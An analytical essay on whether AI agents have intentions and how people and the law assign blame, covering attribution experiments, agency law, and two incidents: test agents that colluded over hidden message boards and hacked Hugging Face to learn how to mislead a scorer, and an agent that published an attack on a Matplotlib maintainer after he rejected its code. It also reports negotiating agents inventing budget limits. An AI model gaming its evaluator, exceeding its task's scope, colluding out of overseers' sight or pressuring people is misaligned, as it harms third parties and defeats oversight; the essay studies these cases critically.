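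Studies using other methods have had mixed results. Kneer cites a 2019 study by Banks that used tasks about false beliefs and white lies. Participants implicitly attributed minds to robots about as much as to humans, but wouldn't explicitly say that robots have minds. He also cites work by Marchesi and colleagues, whose participants often explained a humanoid robot's behaviour in terms of mental states, though less often than a human's. Many people may use mental explanations without having decided whether those explanations are true.

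People may describe a machine with words that seem to imply intention, such as "deceptive", without believing that it intends anything. In a 2024 study led by Andres Rosero, 498 people read about robots that deceived someone. Scimex's *Is it ok for robots to lie?* describes one robot that hid a camera, another that pretended to feel pain to avoid work, and a third that told a woman with Alzheimer's disease that her late husband would be home soon. Participants recognised all three lies as deceptive, and 58% thought the lie about the husband was justifiable, according to Cyprus Mail's *if robots could lie would we be okay with it* (2024). But "deceptive" can describe the effect on the victim, as when people call packaging deceptive, so these answers don't show that participants thought the robots intended anything.

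### Who caused the hack?

The most detailed recent evidence comes from *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, March 2026), which reports five online studies with nearly 700 British and American participants. In the basic story, a user asks a widely used AI system to "generate money quickly", and it hacks into hundreds of bank accounts. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much each party caused the losses, how much blame it deserved and how far it could have foreseen the outcome. They also rated how likely the losses would have been without each party's contribution.

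The first study, with 50 participants, used only this story. Participants gave the AI an average causality rating of 80 and Brown 42. The average gap between the two ratings was 0.78 times the standard deviation of that gap (*d* = 0.78). When participants explained their answers, 26% of the responses mentioned intent or foreseeability, 20% autonomy and 18% the breaking of norms.

The second study varied who chose the goal and the means. The third swapped the roles, so that the AI instructed Brown and he did the hacking. The table gives the average ratings from both studies, with the effect size for the difference in blame.

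| Story | Cause: human | Cause: AI | Blame: human | Blame: AI | *d* for blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown tells the AI to hack | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 | 0.96 |
| Brown asks for money; the AI chooses to hack | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 | 0.48 |
| The AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 | 0.44 |
| The AI tells Brown to hack | 84 | 56 | 87 | 57 | 0.73 |
| The AI asks for money; Brown chooses to hack | 93 | 27 | 94 | 26 | 1.80 |

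When Brown told the AI to hack, participants blamed Brown far more than the AI, even though they thought the losses would have been about as unlikely without Brown as without the AI. Their judgements therefore depended on more than who had made a difference. Whether the hacker was human also mattered. Participants gave a blame rating of 94 to a human who chose to hack after a vague request for money, and 74 to an AI that did the same.

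Once the AI had chosen the means, whether it had also chosen the goal made no significant difference to participants' judgments. Cossette-Lefebvre, who argues that AI systems lack agency because other people assign their goals, puts much more weight on where a goal comes from than these participants did. But they were judging causes and blame, so they might still have agreed with him about agency.

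The fourth study added the company that developed the AI. In one version, the company had learned in testing that the system could suggest attacks on banks and released it anyway. Participants rated Brown, who had ordered the hack, at 86 for causality, the developer at 78 and the AI at 54. In another version, Brown only asked for money and the developer had not tested the system properly. Brown's causality rating was 38, compared with 51 when the story didn't mention a developer. The AI's rating stayed high at 73.

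The fifth study described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hack and an "agentic tool" that carried it out. When Brown had only asked for money, participants rated the model 69 for causality and the tool 78. They rated Brown 25, about half his rating when the story treated the AI as a single system, although he had done the same thing in both versions. Abel and colleagues argue that judgements about agency depend on where an observer draws a system's boundary, and here dividing the AI in two changed how people judged Brown. Participants also blamed the tool more than the model that did the planning, which is surprising if planning makes something an agent. The word "agentic" may have influenced them, since only the tool had that label.

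Carro and Lagnado adopt Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's definition of an agent but vary only one component of it, autonomy, so they acknowledge that they use "agent" and "autonomy" "almost interchangeably". Their "low", "medium" and "high" agency therefore mean different amounts of freedom to choose means and goals. The AI was equally powerful and general in all three versions.

The wording of the stories is also a problem. Participants read that the AI "took the initiative" and "ultimately decided, autonomously" to hack the accounts. Carro and Lagnado interpret the results partly in terms of intention, but they told participants that the AI had made a decision instead of letting them judge whether it had.

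Other recent studies differ on how people divide responsibility between humans and AI. Carro and Lagnado cite Brailsford and colleagues (2025), who found that people tended to hold AI systems more responsible than the humans they worked with on everyday tasks, and Qiao and colleagues (2025), who found that people judged humans and AI similarly in healthcare. The differences may reflect the settings, so none of these results is likely to hold for AI agents in general.

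### What people's judgements can establish

These experiments are good evidence about how people use words. Many people say that a robot intended to deceive someone, while surveys suggest that people think machines can plan to some extent but feel almost nothing. If the ordinary meaning of "intend" required consciousness, we might expect more people to object to describing a robot this way. The results therefore count somewhat against philosophers who say that the everyday concept of intention requires consciousness, but the evidence is weaker because we don't know whether participants were speaking literally.

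The experiments can't establish whether a machine has intentions. English speakers jointly determine what "fish" means, but they were wrong about whales for centuries. Stuart and Kneer likewise say their results don't settle whether machines can properly be blamed. Even if Dennett is right that a system has beliefs whenever attributing them predicts its behaviour well enough, someone would have to test the predictions, and these participants only judged stories that had already ended.

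An experiment can show that people attribute too much agency to something only if somebody already knows how much it has. The triangles in Heider and Simmel's film had no desires, so anyone who sincerely believed that the big one was a bully was mistaken. Nobody has a comparable answer about whether a coding agent that alters a test intends to do so. A researcher who calls it a mistake to attribute that intention needs evidence about the agent, not about the people who describe it.

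Researchers could still find out how much of the attribution comes from the description. They could show people a log of the coding agent's commands, without words such as "decided" or "knew", and ask whether the system altered the test intentionally. They could also call the system an "agent" for half of the participants and a "program" for the rest. That would test Cossette-Lefebvre's suggestion, in Facal's report of the Montreal symposium, that calling AI systems agents encourages people to think of the systems as human and confuses people about responsibility.

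People can also make the opposite mistake. At the same symposium, the philosopher Alexis Morin-Martel described "agentic distrust", a tendency to suspect that the other party in a conversation isn't a real agent. He argued that as language models become harder to distinguish from people, someone might stop expecting explanations or apologies from a human stranger online and treat them as an object to manage or ignore.

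## How investigators and the law treat AI agents

The people in those surveys judged invented stories, and their answers had no consequences. Investigators who have to explain what a real AI system did, and judges who have to decide who is liable for it, can't wait for philosophers to agree about intention.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Each agent had a task from ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well AI systems can exploit a given software flaw. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and written reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and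 collaboration* (2026) reports their findings.

Many of the tasks were impossible because the flaw an agent had to use couldn't produce the required result. Some agents given these tasks found a way to leave messages for one another, and about 1,200 agents eventually exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They soon worked out the answers the benchmark required. But after reading the published paper on ExploitGym, they concluded that a scorer would examine the record of their work and reject any answer they hadn't obtained in the intended way. They began looking for ways to mislead the scorer, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly to learn how the scorer worked.

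The agents were trying to get past a check on how they had got their answers. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI's version of the benchmark had no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

METR used an AI model to classify the reasons that 100 agents wrote down when they joined the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
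|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to tasks, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Exploring an opportunity | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they were supposed to exploit | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

GPT-5.6 Sol classified the scorer as the main reason for about 60 of the agents, and finding solutions or other agents' records as the main reason for about 30. METR didn't have time to check these classifications in detail. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models whose agents took part in the attack, and METR found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying.

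### Goals, intentions or a way of speaking?

The evidence that the agents acted toward goals is very strong. Nobody at OpenAI told them to contact one another or to attack Hugging Face, yet hundreds of them worked toward the same result for days, dividing the work and changing their methods when something failed.

It is also hard to explain what the agents did without a word like "believed". Someone who knew only how OpenAI really scored the tasks would have expected them to submit their answers and stop, but someone who had read what they wrote about the scorer could have predicted that they would keep trying to mislead it. On Dennett's view, that is good evidence that they had a false belief, not just that "belief" is a convenient word. Acting on wrong information isn't enough for a belief, since a satnav with an old map does that when it sends a driver down a closed road. But the agents'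 conclusion about the scorer combined with other things they had written to guide many different actions, which is closer to what a functionalist requires.

Intention also requires commitment, and the evidence for it comes from a few episodes. In one, an agent agreed to try an experiment that would probably ruin its chance of passing, then put it off. When another agent urged it to keep its promise, it wrote that it would, but METR didn't confirm that it ran the experiment. In a second episode, an agent prepared a different experiment but cancelled it minutes before submitting its answer because it judged the risk to its result too high. In a third, another agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset, asked the others for permission, and dropped the idea when one of them objected. These episodes resemble keeping a commitment, reconsidering one for a reason, and treating an option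 as closed. But METR found them by searching more than a thousand very long transcripts, mainly with AI models, so they don't show how reliably the agents behaved this way.

Other evidence counts against a settled plan. Agents often joined the attack without a clear idea of how it would help them, and one of its main coordinators expressed only a general hope of finding something useful. A commenter on an investigator's post, originally from Planned Obsolescence, offered the simpler explanation that the system was trying very hard to complete its task, and that communicating and hiding information helped it do so. This explains much of what happened, although it still describes the system as trying. It fits less well with the agents that gave up their own chances of success to help others. However, some of those agents had already concluded that they would almost certainly fail, and an OpenAI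 researcher told METR that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases.

The test Ward and colleagues proposed could help decide between these explanations. If researchers told some agents that nobody would check how they got their answers, and those agents then left Hugging Face alone, that would suggest the others had attacked it to get past the scorer. METR couldn't run this test on the main model, because OpenAI had shut off access to it after the incident.

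The agents often wrote that the attack was outside the scope of their task, but this rarely stopped them. One gave "task impossible, peers doing it" as its reasons for continuing. Another refused to take part because it considered the attack malicious. A commenter on a forum copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, wanted to know that agent's name, so that "virtuous agents are honored and remembered".

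That name could refer to one run or to the model. METR counts each run of a model as an agent, and about 95% of the agents in the attack were runs of a single model, so the agent that refused was probably a run of that model too. If the run is the agent, one agent refused and hundreds didn't, but if the model is the agent, it probably both refused and attacked, and it makes little sense to praise it for refusing.

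### The agent that attacked a maintainer

In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a small improvement to Matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written about him (Willison 2026, *12th February 2026*). In the post, the agent accused Shambaugh of "gatekeeping" and said he had "decided that AI agents aren't welcome contributors", according to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*. Shambaugh, in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, calls the post an attempt to damage his reputation and shame him into accepting the code.

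The person who ran the agent later came forward anonymously and said it had been a social experiment. He published the plain-English file that set the agent's personality. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open source developer*, he mostly sent the agent short messages such as "Any blog updates?" and "Respond how you want." He says he didn't ask for the post about Shambaugh or read it before it appeared. He then left the agent running for another six days.

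If the operator's account is true, he chose the agent's personality and let it publish without review, while the system chose whom to write about, what to say and when. But the account is unverified, and he had an obvious motive to play down his part. 404 Media also warns that people have passed off human activity as the work of AI agents, notably on Moltbook, a social network for such agents.

The evidence that the agent had an intention is weaker here than in the Hugging Face incident, even if the operator is telling the truth. The agent may have written the post to get its code accepted. Or it may have habitually blogged about whatever happened, in the style its personality file encouraged, and the operator's question about updates suggests he expected regular posts. A single post fits both explanations, whereas METR could compare what many agents wrote with what they did over several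 days. Whatever the agent intended, the operator decided to leave it running afterwards.

### Acting for a principal

In law, an agent is someone who acts on behalf of another person, called the principal. If a gallery sends a buyer to an auction and she makes the winning bid, the gallery has to pay. She has actual authority to bid if the gallery's instructions give her good reason to believe she may. She can also have apparent authority if the gallery has given the auctioneer good reason to believe she may bid. The gallery may then have to pay £15,000 for a painting even if it had privately told her to stop at £10,000.

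In *The Phantom Agent*, a paper from Stanford's Center for Legal Informatics, Gervais and Nay (2026) explain that a principal who gives an agent discretion takes on the risk of how the agent uses it. Similarly, an employer is liable if an employee wrongfully harms someone in the course of the job. The gallery's buyer acts intentionally, but the gallery has to pay because of what it authorised or appeared to authorise. Lawyers can therefore apply much of the same reasoning to a machine.

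The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law for US states, uses the word "agent" for software. Gervais and Nay note that under this act and a similar federal one, "electronic agents" can form a contract without a human reviewing the transaction at the time. For example, if a bakery's program orders flour whenever fewer than 20 sacks are left, and a mill's program accepts the order while everyone at both companies is asleep, the bakery and the mill have a contract. Neither program has to intend anything, because the companies supplied the necessary intent when they decided to use the programs for this purpose.

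The bakery's program is hardly more sophisticated than a thermostat, so the law already recognises agents that lack agency in the standard sense. Unlike the program, however, the gallery's buyer is a legal person who can be at fault and whom the gallery could sue for overspending.

Courts don't look very deeply into human minds in contract cases either. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man who had signed an agreement to sell his farm said he had only been joking. The court judged him by how his words and conduct would reasonably have seemed to the buyer, and enforced the agreement.

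### Inferring intent and imputing it

Gervais and Nay conclude from such rules that the law uses intent to allocate responsibility, not to describe what is happening in a mind. They also cite criminal law, where courts usually infer intent from the circumstances. For example, if a man buys poison, looks up the fatal dose and puts it in his aunt's tea, a jury can conclude without a confession that he meant to kill her.

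Courts sometimes go further and impute intent, meaning they assign it to someone by a rule. On the usual view, a company has no mind of its own, but US courts have convicted companies of crimes since the early twentieth century by treating an employee's state of mind as the company's. Courts have also added together what several employees knew. If one bank clerk knows that a customer withdrew $6,000 in the morning and another knows that he withdrew $6,000 in the afternoon, a court may hold that the bank knew he had withdrawn $12,000, though no single employee did. The theory that companies are agents in their own right could justify this, but courts don't need it. Gervais and Nay call the practice an explicit legal fiction.

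Imputed intent supports their conclusion better than inferred intent does. The jury in the poisoning case is trying to find out what the man intended, and it could be wrong. If intent were only a tool for allocating responsibility, there would seem to be no fact for the jury to get wrong.

Legal intent can also be broader than intention in the philosophical sense. By Ward and colleagues' definition, Bob didn't intend to destroy Alice's car when he set fire to his garage, though he knew the car would burn. In tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as property damage, a person can intend a harm merely by acting with the knowledge that it is substantially certain to happen, so Bob would have destroyed the car intentionally. Even if a court treated an AI system's conduct as intentional, that wouldn't show that the system had an intention in Bratman's sense.

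### Status, attribution and five factors

Gervais and Nay propose separating legal status from attribution. Status concerns whether an AI system is a legal person with rights and duties, and they think it shouldn't be. Attribution concerns whether the law should treat the system's conduct as intentional for some particular purpose, and which people or companies should answer for it. They compare AI systems to animals, which pursue goals and adapt to obstacles. The law generally doesn't attribute intent to a dog that bites someone, but it may hold the owner liable.

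They suggest that courts consider five factors when deciding whether to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional. The table applies these factors to the two incidents.

| Factor | Hugging Face | Matplotlib |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy and initiative | High: nobody asked for the attack | High, if the operator's account is true |
| Goal persistence | High: several days of changing methods | Unclear from a single post |
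| Inducement of reliance (whether its design leads people to trust it) | Hardly relevant | Hardly relevant |
| Opacity | Partial: written reasoning exists, but there is too much for people to read | Partial: the personality file is public, but who chose to publish the post is unverified |
| Deployment context | High risk: tests of hacking, with some safeguards off | Public posts about a named person |

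Only autonomy and persistence concern how the system pursues its goals. Opacity concerns how well anyone can explain its behaviour, and Gervais and Nay think that greater opacity can strengthen the case for treating the conduct as intentional. This makes some sense as a way to stop a company from escaping liability because nobody can reconstruct what its system did. It would be an odd way to discover whether the system had an intention, since a lack of evidence doesn't make an intention more likely. They accept that the factors don't establish real intent, and that the same conduct might count as intentional in tort law but not in criminal law.

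They also report two experiments. In one, an agent tried to build software while the researchers' setup caused repeated failures. In 50 trials, it sometimes gave up but never switched to a different goal. In the other, pairs of agents negotiated a software licence 100 times and always reached an agreement, sometimes by inventing budget limits that weren't in their instructions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, designed and ran both experiments and first evaluated the results with little human guidance, so the results need independent replication. The agent in the first experiment also had no good reason to change its goal, so keeping it is weak evidence of commitment.

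Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026), lawyers at the firm Jones Walker, point out that courts have not adopted the five factors as a test. The factors also have no weights, so two judges could agree on every row of the table and still reach different results.

### Shifting the blame

If courts and companies say that AI systems act intentionally, people may find it easier to blame the systems for what those people allowed. Timaite and Castelle raised this worry about companies that build AI models. Truthdig's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem*, an article by a bioethicist, calls the excuse that the agent did it "responsibility laundering". The article is mainly an argument against making AI systems legal persons, which Gervais and Nay also oppose. But the excuse doesn't depend on legal personhood. The Matplotlib operator used a version of it when he said that his agent had acted on its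 own.

Gervais and Nay reply that people shift blame more easily when the law ignores what AI systems do, because everyone involved can then use the system's autonomy as an excuse. If the law attributes the system's conduct to the people behind it, that excuse no longer works. This is a good reply, but it succeeds because of the rule about who is responsible for the conduct, not because anyone describes the conduct as intentional.

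Lawmakers and tribunals can adopt such a rule without mentioning the machine's intentions. According to the Jones Walker article, a 2025 California law prevents anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from defending a civil claim by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still argue that they couldn't have foreseen the harm or that something else caused it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its website chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own statements.

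Attributing intent to an AI agent matters more when a legal claim requires intent. Suppose a company's negotiating agent invents a budget limit to get a lower price, and nobody at the company knows. If fraud requires a knowing lie, the seller can't prove fraud by looking only at the company's staff. Treating the agent's false statement as a deliberate lie by the company would close this gap, but a legislature could also make companies liable for false statements by their software.

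Agency law may give less help when a system goes far beyond its instructions. Gervais and Nay argue that a broad mandate puts more risk on the principal, but the ExploitGym instructions were narrow and allowed each agent to use only one specified flaw. A company in OpenAI's position could argue that it had never authorised an attack on anyone else. A claim against it might depend on how carefully it had run the tests and what it knew beforehand. Several researchers told METR that the models had tended to create unauthorised message boards since at least May. OpenAI had also paused some evaluations in early July to fix a security problem that agents had exploited, and restarted them on 7 July, the day before the main message board appeared. A court could decide whether its precautions were reasonable without deciding whether the agents had intentions.

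These rules don't help a victim who can't find the person responsible. The Matplotlib operator remained anonymous even when he apologised. The Truthdig article proposes that every agent that acts in public should have a publicly named person who authorised what it may do, can stop it at any time, and is answerable if it exceeds its permissions. Under that proposal, Shambaugh would have known whom to ask to switch the agent off.
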